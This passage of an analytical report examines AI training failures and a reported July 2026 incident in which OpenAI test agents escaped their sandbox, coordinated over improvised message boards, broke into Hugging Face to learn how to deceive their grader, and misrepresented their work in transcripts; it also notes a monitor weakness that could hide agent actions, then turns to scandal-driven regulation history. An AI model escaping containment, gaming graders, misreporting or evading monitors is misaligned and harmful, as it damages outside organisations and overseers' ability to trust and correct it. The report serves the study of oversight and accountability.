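The clearest repairs came from better information. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for being right rather than seeming right, the models became more accurate and misled the judges far less often. In the critics' rerun, giving both the reward model and the trained model the whole story raised accuracy to 72%. But both groups of researchers had an answer key, and people use RLHF largely because most of what they want from a chatbot doesn't come with one. Without an answer key, repairing the cause means paying for judges who have the time and knowledge to check the work.

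Inoculation prompting is a partial fix. It leaves the flawed coding tests in place and even permits the cheating, so a developer still has to fix the tests. But it addresses why cheating leads to wider misconduct, which probably explains why it worked much better than chat training on Anthropic's agentic evaluations.

Training away symptoms made most of the models in these experiments safer in ordinary use, and for a mild fault that may be enough. But a developer can't distinguish it from a real repair using the tests that guided the fix, because a model will pass those either way. Many researchers have the same concern about penalizing a model for the bad intentions it writes in its visible reasoning, since it may stop writing them down and still act on them.

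Reading a model's internal activity might settle the matter one day. Wen's team tried a method that does this, and it did hardly better than guessing on a programming model they had trained, whose faults nobody had planted. The same method had detected deliberately planted faults almost perfectly.

For now the most practical check is to test a model in settings that the fix did not cover, as Anthropic did when it tried its chat-trained models on agentic tasks. This works best if the developers know what went wrong in training, since otherwise they are unlikely to guess that the word "fishing" matters. Even then, they can keep some of the tests that first exposed a failure out of the training meant to fix it, so that those tests can still catch the failure if it remains.

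## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and the changes that followed

The experiments on hidden failures harmed nobody outside the laboratory, but in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and copied some private data. (An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using software tools.) The damage was tiny compared with that of Enron or the 737 MAX, but this is the closest AI has come to a public scandal about a feedback channel, because the agents were trying to fool the program that graded them and an outside company told the public first.

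### A test the agents tried to fool

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Many of those were probably impossible, since the test's makers had unintentionally included flaws that nobody could exploit. To learn what the models could do, OpenAI ran them without many of the safeguards it applies to the versions customers use.

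OpenAI let two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate how the agents had behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

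METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. It found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags, but they had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. Hundreds of them therefore began looking for a general way to deceive the scorer, and METR concluded that the attack grew out of this effort. The first reports, including Fortune (2026) in late July, had instead described the agents as looking through Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass.

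OpenAI still lists the search for solutions online as a primary cause, but it agrees that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right flag because of what they believed about the scorer.

The cheating became a public incident partly because the agents overestimated what the scorer checked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so an agent that simply submitted one would have passed. That would have been ordinary reward hacking, and the only trace in the results would have been a score that was too high.

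Agents also tampered with the evidence that people would use to judge them. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated misrepresented some of what the agent had done, though always on a small scale. METR's own conclusions are also less certain because its team delegated much of the reading of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. The finding about the scorer is probably right because it rests on messages and reasoning from many agents, but nobody has read the whole record.

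OpenAI traced part of the behavior to training. The model mainly responsible was experimental, and OpenAI never intended to release it. During one training run that contributed to the model, elaborate cheating became more common, and the training then reinforced it. Agents that were supposed to be separate also passed information to each other more often. Some agents called the attack unethical and left, while others reasoned that it was outside their task but joined anyway.

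### Two months of warnings

OpenAI staff had the first warning in late May, when a team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On July 4 the agents' activity took down an internal service. The security team closed some of the gaps and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board, and OpenAI resumed its tests. The managers in charge of that response did not know about the message board or what it meant. By July 8 the agents had a new one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company's technical report describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

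As at Boeing, the people who decided whether to carry on lacked information that some of their colleagues had.

On July 16 Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It did not know whose agent it was, and it had told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 19 OpenAI's security system flagged suspicious activity on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI's investigators linked that activity to Hugging Face on July 20, and OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on July 21. OpenAI (2026) presented that first admission as a partnership between the two companies to deal with the incident.

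Hugging Face supplied the outside signal because it could detect the break-in and publish what it knew without asking OpenAI. OpenAI would probably have found the agents anyway, because its own alert had a different cause. But OpenAI would then have had much more control over what the public learned and when.

OpenAI had already built tools that might have stopped the attack. It monitors the written reasoning of many of its models for signs of misconduct, but it had not turned the monitors on for these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitors after learning what the agents had done. It also reports that the instructions and software surrounding the public ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test by a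 factor of more than 100, but it did not apply these protections to its most capable models internally.

METR and Redwood did not examine why the warnings went unheeded. OpenAI chose the dates they could study and excluded the earlier incidents in training, its own investigation and its planned fixes from their review. The public's information about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. After an air crash, the NTSB can examine the manufacturer and the regulator without their consent.

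### Voluntary and binding responses

Most of what AI companies and governments have done since July is voluntary, and some measures that look like responses came first.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| July 6 | Illinois enacts a law on AI audits | Binding, but came before the attack |
| Before July 21, reportedly | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) begins investigating AI companies | Official, but came before OpenAI's disclosure |
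| July and August | OpenAI pauses some of its training | Voluntary |
| August 26 | OpenAI announces compulsory monitoring of its most capable models | Internal rule |
| September | OpenAI proposes safety cases for frontier training | Voluntary |
| September 12 | Anthropic and OpenAI pledge to embed outside evaluators | Voluntary |
| By September 25 | OpenAI pauses training again | Voluntary |
| September 28 | Press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Voluntary |
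| September 29 | Six companies sign the White House accord | Voluntary |
| November | California sues OpenAI | Compulsory, but undecided |

Illinois's governor signed the audit law five days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. New York had also finalized its law on advanced AI models, the RAISE Act, by April, according to Mondaq, though it does not take effect until January 2027. The attack therefore prompted neither law. Both are evidence that governments can act before a scandal, but their effectiveness is still unproven.

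The FTC's investigation is a less certain case. An official confirmed it to Reuters on September 30, and Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI admitted its role. The attack may have given the agency more to investigate, but it can't have led the agency to start. Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry, which Axios reported in September, was a direct response to the break-in.

California's lawsuit has more force than anything else that followed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. A court may reject these allegations, but it can also make OpenAI hand over documents that METR's investigators had no right to see.

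### Two rounds of pauses

On July 20, OpenAI shut down the service its agents had compromised. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and it held back its largest planned training run. These measures delayed its work and cost it money, and no regulator ordered them.

The changes' effect on the pace of development is harder to judge. In August, tests suggested that OpenAI's next flagship model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking ability, and the company restricted it further. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the computing power devoted to Astra-class models fell by about 59% the next week, while the amount devoted to other models rose by about 17%, offsetting most of the decline. Pausing one model can still be good for safety if the others are less dangerous, but it doesn't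 mean that the company has slowed down.

The largest training run was still on hold when OpenAI published its findings on August 26. It restarted two days later, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability, according to its August 31 announcement, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In July, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported.

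OpenAI's August rules address the causes it had found. Every training run or test in which a capable model uses tools must now have a monitor reading the model's reasoning. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company is also training models to stop safely when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from other agents.

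On September 20, less than a month after OpenAI announced these rules, an agent in training again got past its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked that pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

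Then, on September 28, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests. This is the episode's best evidence for iterative correction. The company held back a product over its own test results, before any customer could be harmed. It may have done so because another embarrassment would have hurt it more than the delay, but a scandal is supposed to create that incentive.

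Even so, OpenAI made all the decisions to pause and resume, and it judged for itself whether a safeguard was good enough. The written safety cases it proposed in September might have exposed the rise in cheating during training if the people writing them had looked for it.

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the accord as a single page that sets out four layers of protection. Companies are to monitor their models during training and use, partly to prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to computer systems. An internal team makes sure the controls work, outside auditors or evaluators assess them, and an independent board committee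 oversees the results.

The first of those promises closely fits the Hugging Face attack. But Trump called the arrangement "self-policing", and the accord has no penalties. In June, before the attack became known, he had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before release. The law firm regards that scheme as a firmer approach. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force.

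Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what makes one independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that had helped design the controls, give it a narrow task and publish the favorable result. Desai's own firm sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter standards, but the history of auditing supports her argument. As she describes it, the accord would allow the mix of internal and external audit work that American law has banned since the Enron scandal.

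The signatories met administration officials on December 3 to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. They would also "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by then. The dates make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its word. The agreement does not provide for anyone to inspect the auditors, the job that Congress gave the PCAOB in 2002.

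### What embedded evaluators may see

The pledge to embed outside evaluators inside AI companies goes further than the accord. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made it on September 12, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for the pledge. Outsiders used to test a model just before its release, but the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so a pre-release test could not have caught it. Apollo is itself an evaluator and wants this work, but the timeline supports its argument.

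Outside review existed before the attack. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The terms of such reviews could be restrictive. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

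Anthropic began to carry out the pledge in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a METR team has begun to receive employee-like access and that METR will publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from holding equity in the company. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's publications. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

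These are the strongest terms that any AI company has announced since the attack. Anthropic compares them to stationing government examiners inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners, and nothing obliges Anthropic to keep METR. The main test will come when METR writes a report that Anthropic doesn't want published.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four evaluators. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for model faults such as deception and reward hacking. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

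This falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. In the commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He fears that the company is retreating from that pledge to the weaker commitment in the accord.

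Limits on whom evaluators can talk to could matter a great deal. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a reprint of an NPR story, reports that Apollo's team can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. According to Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that no standards for this kind of work exist yet.

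An evaluator working under those rules in June might never have met the team that had seen the message board. The rules also recreate part of Boeing's old arrangement, in which company managers stood between the engineers and the FAA.

### What they may publish

The evaluators have mostly avoided the conflict of interest that corrupted auditing and credit rating. METR accepted no payment for investigating the attack, and Transluce is accepting none for its pilot, although OpenAI provides the computing. For METR's investigation, that meant about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models.

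Outside investigators still depend on OpenAI for access. METR's investigators acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this affected some of their decisions while drafting the report and agreeing redactions. They stand by their conclusions. Linda DeAngelo's argument about auditors' dependence on fees also applies to investigators' dependence on access.

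Publication rules have improved, but unevenly. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a separate review by METR and Redwood between July 21 and August 11. The evaluators found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. The evaluators could not reveal what OpenAI had removed from the summary. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses in its main safeguards, but they had not verified this.

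In September, OpenAI asked for time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). A delay is sensible for security flaws, which others could exploit, but the delay works best if someone outside OpenAI then checks the fixes.

Under the November terms, Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't demand a cut merely because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Transluce can also say whether OpenAI's restrictions changed its conclusions, and it will send an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

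Transluce's agreement also bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was one of those. If Transluce found the same tendencies in that model's successor, it could tell the board committee but not the public.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not let OpenAI set different terms for each evaluator and have the final say on much of what they examine. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, so it is not neutral, but the evaluators' announcements support most of its description. The headline goes too far, because evaluators who can publish their methods, complain about missing evidence and appeal to a board committee have more independence than METR had in June.

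Independence also requires somebody to act on what the evaluators find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations may "not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI still make those decisions themselves. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation. Companies could agree to that now, but without a law they would also decide which cases were the worst.

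## How often scandal brings reform, and whether reform lasts

Governments may yet answer the Hugging Face attack with binding rules. Laws followed the Enron and 737 MAX scandals, but people remember those cases partly for that reason, so they may overstate how often scandal brings reform. A fairer estimate also has to include scandals that led to nothing and misconduct that never became a scandal.

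### Two centuries of scandals and regulations

In *Corporate Scandals and Regulation* (2018), the accounting professors Hail, Tahoun and Wang tried to count corporate scandals and new regulations in 26 countries from 1800 to 2015. They searched leading newspapers and histories of accounting, then asked local experts to check the results. Misconduct counted as a scandal only if it hurt outsiders, such as investors, and caused a public outcry. They found 2,244 corporate scandals, from false accounts to bribery, and 1,081 new regulations on accounting and investor protection.

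Scandals and regulations have both become far more common since 1970. The average year before then had 4.2 scandals and 2.4 regulations across all the countries, compared with 33.1 and 14.7 since. Any two things that grow with wealth and newspaper coverage will seem related, so the researchers tested whether scandals in the previous three years helped to predict a new regulation, after allowing for a country's recent regulations, wealth, inflation and lasting differences from other countries. They also tested the reverse, whether regulations helped to predict scandals. Despite its name, this method, a Granger causality test, shows only which event tends to come first.

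Scandals predicted regulation, but only modestly. After three years in a row with a scandal, a country was 6 percentage points more likely to adopt a new regulation the next year than after three years without one. A 2017 draft by Hail and colleagues gives the increase as 16% to 22%. If those yearly chances stayed constant for five years, the chance of at least one new regulation would be 71% with scandals and 58% without them. Countries therefore often adopt regulation without a recent scandal, and a scandal does not guarantee new regulation.

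The link is also fragile. Scandals and laws both come in international waves, such as the one in 2002. When the researchers removed these waves by comparing countries only within the same year, the link was statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5% level. For accounting scandals and accounting rules alone, it disappeared once they controlled for wealth and inflation.

The link between scandal and reform was absent before 1946, present from 1946 to 2015, and absent again in the years from 1970 taken alone, so it seems to come mainly from the quarter-century after the Second World War. Before 1946, fewer governments had to answer to voters, and conquerors and colonial powers imposed many laws. Since 1970, scandals have been so frequent that there are few scandal-free years for comparison. Japan, for example, had only eight. Regulators may also have become quicker to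 react. Enron and the 2008 financial crisis, the usual examples of reform after scandal, belong to this later period, in which the statistics show no reliable link.

The comparison between countries is more encouraging. New regulations in Britain helped to predict new regulations elsewhere, while British scandals did not. A country may be able to adopt another country's rules without first having a scandal like the one that produced them.

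### Regulations that come before scandals

The test of whether scandals follow regulation gave a stronger result than the reverse test. A country was 12 percentage points more likely to have a scandal after three straight years of new regulation than after three years with none. The pattern held in 15 of the 26 countries when each was tested separately. Finland was the only country where scandals became less likely after regulation, and that effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

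Hail and colleagues offer several explanations. Companies may move their misconduct to areas the new rules don't cover, governments may fail to enforce the rules, or the rules may backfire. A more benign possibility is that a rule gives officials a way to recognize and prosecute misconduct. For example, American companies used to treat foreign bribes as a cost of doing business. Congress banned them in 1977, and the SEC brought eight cases in the next ten years and more than 50 within twenty.

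The researchers can't tell these explanations apart, and they also can't tell what explains the link from scandals to regulation. Officials who pass a law after a scandal may want to fix the problem, to look busy while protecting the industry, or to advance an ideology they already held.

They nevertheless conclude that their results cast doubt on whether regulation serves the public. This goes further than the evidence allows, because effective regulation can increase the number of visible scandals. Suppose companies commit 100 frauds a year and investigators find 10% of them, which makes 10 scandals. If a new law halves the number of frauds to 50 but raises the share found to 30%, the number of scandals rises to 15. KPMG's theft of inspection lists is a real example of a scandal that depended on a reform, since there were no government-backed inspections to cheat on before 2002.

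### The frauds that nobody finds

Much therefore depends on the share of misconduct that people detect. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played a large part in detecting them. Detection did not rely on investors, the SEC and auditors, although they are the obvious candidates. People were more likely to come forward if they had access to information or stood to receive money for it. Concern for reputation generally mattered little, except to journalists working on large cases.

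That study covered only frauds that somebody had exposed. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023), the same economists used Arthur Andersen's collapse to estimate how many frauds nobody exposes. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed companies in 2001. After Enron, those companies all had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look hard for problems. Journalists were also looking for similar frauds among Andersen's clients, as were short sellers, who profit when a share price falls.

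The economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They assumed that Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies, and that the extra scrutiny had exposed all of it. On those assumptions, the calculation is simple:

share of fraud normally detected = rate of exposed fraud at other companies / rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients

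If investigators exposed fraud at 6% of Andersen's former clients and 2% of other companies, for instance, it would mean they normally detect a third of fraud. The economists' actual best estimate was 33%, with a range of 24% to 45%.

Some evidence supports the assumption that Andersen's clients were typical. On eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting for 1998 to 2000, they looked no worse than other companies. From 2004 to 2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded, the two groups again had similar rates of exposed misconduct. This suggests the scrutiny exposed misconduct that would otherwise have stayed hidden. If it had only sped up discovery, the other companies should have had higher rates in those years.

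The estimate assumes that scrutiny exposed every fraud by Andersen's former clients, which is surely false, and any fraud they still hid would put the true detection rate below a third. The estimate could also be too low. New auditors anxious to distance themselves from Andersen may have demanded corrections to accounts that other auditors would have accepted, and such corrections are one of the two measures behind the 33%. The detection rate was 47% for shareholder lawsuits and 52% for SEC enforcement, which depend less on auditors. These cases are also alleged frauds, since the companies settled before any court decided whether they had intended to deceive. A third to a half is probably a safer summary than a third.

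Most detected frauds never become scandals. Hail and colleagues included only cases that drew a public outcry, which were a small fraction of the American misconduct cases recorded in other databases. Scandals are therefore a selected sample of failures, even among listed companies. These companies must keep accounts and submit to audits, and shareholders can sue them, yet at least half of their fraud apparently stayed hidden.

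### Coffee and Romano on what happens to crisis laws

The data on regulations offer limited evidence that reforms last. In their 2017 draft, Hail and colleagues reported finding only 12 events that clearly repealed or substantially loosened a rule, and they left these out of their main tests. But a count like this would miss most cases in which a government weakens a law without repealing it, by cutting a regulator's budget, granting exemptions or enforcing the law less.

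In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, the Columbia law professor John Coffee argues that financial reforms normally weaken quietly after a crisis, a pattern he calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve". Drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, he reasons that investors are numerous and scattered, so each has little reason to lobby, while banks are few, rich and well organized. A crisis briefly reverses the banks' advantage, because ambitious politicians find it worthwhile to organize an angry public. Once the anger fades, officials implement the new law half-heartedly, enforce it weakly and eventually cut it back.

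Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, describes how Dodd-Frank was weakened. Regulators drafted rules on bankers' bonuses but never adopted them, and Congress raised the threshold at which a bank automatically faces the closest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. The American financial laws of the 1930s, by contrast, survived almost intact for about half a century. Coffee suggests that the 1930s reforms had more vivid villains and remedies that fitted them better, whereas few voters in 2010 understood the rules meant to stop one bank's failure from spreading. He found no comparable retreat in Europe, where reform had come more slowly but no single election could change the European Commission's attitude.

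Coffee's oldest example of the curve, the South Sea Bubble of 1720, doesn't fit. He writes that an infuriated Parliament passed the Bubble Act in response, but Hail and colleagues note that Parliament passed it in June, before the bubble burst in September and October. Coffee himself mentions that the South Sea Company supported the Act to get rid of competitors, which makes the Act a better example of capture than of reform.

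Roberta Romano, the Yale law professor who criticized Sarbanes-Oxley's ban on consulting, has nearly the opposite complaint. She argues that Congress legislates during a crisis, before anyone properly understands the causes, and that its mistakes are hard to undo because the American political system makes any law difficult to repeal. Her *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass* traces that act's costly implementation to its political origins. She has proposed that Congress require itself to review crisis laws after a few years.

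Coffee accepts that hurried laws contain errors, such as the expensive internal-control audit that Sarbanes-Oxley led to for small companies. But he says the industry usually gets such errors removed quickly, and that the greater danger is losing the useful parts too. A compulsory review would help with the errors that concern Romano, but it might put the useful parts at more risk, since lobbyists could prepare for a fixed date long after the public had stopped paying attention.

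The cases partly support Romano. Sarbanes-Oxley took nine months and contained the consulting ban she criticized, while the aircraft certification act took 26 months and closely matched the failures behind the MAX crashes. But Dodd-Frank took three years, and its rule on ratings in bond documents still froze a market.

Romano's case is weaker on cost. Dyck and colleagues estimate that fraud destroyed $254 billion of shareholders' wealth in 2004, while complying with Sarbanes-Oxley cost about $20 billion a year. The act would pay for itself with only a small reduction in the share of large companies committing fraud, from 10% to 9%. Dyck and colleagues did not test whether it had achieved this.

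### Scandals that rescued stalled laws

Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee, political scientists at Oxford and Harvard, are more hopeful than either law professor. Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026), a review of their book *Billionaire Backlash*, describes their argument that corporate scandals are among the few things that can break big companies' hold on government. Most people have vague opinions about regulation and don't act on them. A scandal can turn those opinions into outrage, and for a while politicians find it too embarrassing to side with the companies.

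Even after the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act was stuck in the Senate in April 2010. Then Senator Carl Levin questioned Goldman Sachs executives for 11 hours about emails in which staff disparaged investments the bank was selling to its clients. Opposition in the Senate collapsed almost overnight, and the act became law within three months. According to Culpepper and Lee, opposing the act had become too politically damaging, though nobody in Congress had changed their mind about its contents.

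Their other main example is the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR. By June 2013, lobbying and more than 3,000 amendments had almost defeated the bill. Days later, newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance, and the European Parliament approved the bill the following March with only ten votes against. The law did not take effect until May 2018. It was only loosely related to the scandal, since the outrage was about a government's spying and the GDPR mainly governs what companies and other organizations do with personal data.

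Both laws already existed in draft when the scandal broke. Anyone who expects an AI scandal therefore has a practical reason to write good rules beforehand. Drafting early also answers part of Romano's objection, because people can work carefully while nobody is in a panic.

Culpepper and Lee also discuss scandals that changed little. In 2015 journalists revealed that Exxon's own scientists had understood global warming decades earlier, but American climate policy hardly changed. Culpepper and Lee's explanation is that most Americans had already made up their minds about climate change, whereas few had firm opinions about financial rules in 2010. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, 31% of Democrats but only 14% of Republicans blamed a lack of regulation. Prospect objects that the book's best examples are all at least ten years old, and that divided media may since have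 made shared outrage much rarer. Two recent failures can't establish that, but they are a reason not to count on another Levin hearing.

### The cases side by side

Where no binding rule followed a failure, the reform lag column gives the speed of any voluntary correction.

| What was captured or faulty | Outside signal | Who acted | Reform lag | What changed | What was lost or weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
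| American company audits | Bankruptcy of Enron, then fraud at WorldCom | Congress | 9 months | New regulator, inspections, ban on most consulting | Exemptions for smaller companies, cuts to the regulator's budget |
| British company audits | Collapse of Carillion | The audit regulator | No law almost nine years later | Heavier fines, closer supervision | The whole bill, dropped in 2026 |
| Corporate credit ratings | Bankruptcy of Enron | Congress | Almost 5 years | Registration, disclosure, inspections | Little, and Congress added to the law in 2010 |
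| Mortgage credit ratings | Mass defaults | Congress, then the SEC | 3 years, or 7 to the main SEC rules | Yearly examinations, easier lawsuits | Liability for ratings in bond documents, the plan to assign agencies |
| Certification of the 737 MAX | Two crashes | Foreign regulators, the FAA, Congress | 26 months | Duty to disclose, direct contact with the FAA | Deadline for modern crew alerts, waived for two versions |
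| Pollution audits in Gujarat | Independent re-measurement | State regulator, High Court | 6 years from 2009 | Random assignment, fixed fees | Random re-checks, not adopted |
| SWE-bench Verified | Engineers' reviews | OpenAI | No binding rule, withdrawal after 18 months | OpenAI stopped reporting scores | The recommended replacement, also faulty |
| User ratings of GPT-4o | Public ridicule | OpenAI | No binding rule, rollback within days | Tests and training against sycophancy | Removal of GPT-4o, reversed for paying users |
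| OpenAI's tests of hacking ability | Hugging Face's announcement | AI companies, the White House | No binding rule by early December 2026 | Compulsory monitoring at OpenAI, outside evaluators | Too early to tell |

Greater harm does not reliably bring faster reform. Congress took nine months to respond to accounting frauds and 26 months to respond to 346 deaths. Gujarat took six years to respond after everyone involved had agreed that the audits were unreliable.

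A single failure was often not enough, either. The Senate's tougher audit bill was stuck until WorldCom's confession, and regulators grounded the MAX only after the second crash. After Enron, Congress passed only a mild law to address lenient credit ratings. It took a worldwide financial crisis to produce a stronger one, Dodd-Frank, and even then the bill needed Levin's hearing to pass. A second failure may not be enough either. In Britain, the travel company Thomas Cook collapsed in 2019 amid similar questions about its accounts, and Parliament still passed no audit law.

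In most cases, someone close to the work noticed the problem before the scandal. Carl Bass objected to Enron's accounting, a Boeing test pilot called his own slow response to MCAS catastrophic, and OpenAI's testers thought the new GPT-4o felt wrong. Better detection would therefore have helped less than a rule requiring someone with authority to listen to such warnings. The 2020 aircraft act is the only law in the table that directly addresses this.

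The American laws also left the original conflict of interest largely in place, since firms still pay those who judge them. Only Gujarat took both the choice of auditor and control of the fee away from the audited firms, and its regulator had evidence from a field experiment that this worked.

Coffee's curve fits these cases only loosely. No government in the table has repealed a whole reform. The ban on most consulting by auditors has lasted 24 years, and the PCAOB has survived an attempt to abolish it. Reforms lost more before they took effect than afterwards. Congress replaced the rating-agency board with a study, Britain never passed its bill, and Gujarat left out the re-checks. People who want to protect a reform probably need to watch its drafting and first years at least as closely as its later decline.

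The AI companies corrected some faults much faster than any government in the table, mainly because they needed nobody's permission. For the same reason, they can easily reverse a correction, as OpenAI did when it returned GPT-4o to paying customers.

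## Whether AI failures will be visible, survivable and slow enough to correct

AI companies have quickly corrected faults that embarrassed them in public. That speed will help only if later failures also come to light, do damage people can recover from, and leave time to act before a worse one. AI failures probably meet these conditions in some uses and not in others.

### Broken code and bad advice

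Programming is the optimists' best example. When a coding model writes a program that crashes, the programmer finds out within minutes and has reason to complain. The same goes for a warehouse robot that drops boxes. Customers will notice many such failures even if the raters who trained the model missed them, and a company that ignored the complaints would lose business to its rivals. But some coding faults stay hidden, since a program with a security hole can run normally for years.

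Bad advice is hard to notice because people rarely learn what would have happened with different advice. Suppose a chatbot's financial advice is a little too agreeable, and the share of its users who make a costly mistake in a year rises from 5% to 5.5%. Among 100 million users, that is 500,000 extra mistakes. But no user could tell whether the chatbot was to blame, since ten of every eleven people who made a mistake would have made one anyway.

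A company could test for the harm by giving each of two versions of the chatbot to about 31,000 randomly chosen people, which would give it an 80% chance of finding the difference with a standard statistical test. Large AI companies have more than enough users for that. But they would have to track people's finances for a year, which raises privacy problems, and they would be paying to learn that a popular product does harm. OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o measured ratings and usage, which are much cheaper to collect.

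Persuasion is worse still, because people who come to believe something false have no reason to complain about the conversation that convinced them.

### Christiano's slow failure

Paul Christiano develops this problem further in *What failure looks like* (2019), which distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are hard to measure. It is easier to tell whether you have persuaded people than whether you have helped them work out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. Trial and error works well on easily measured goals. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects progress on these goals to increasingly outpace progress on the others.

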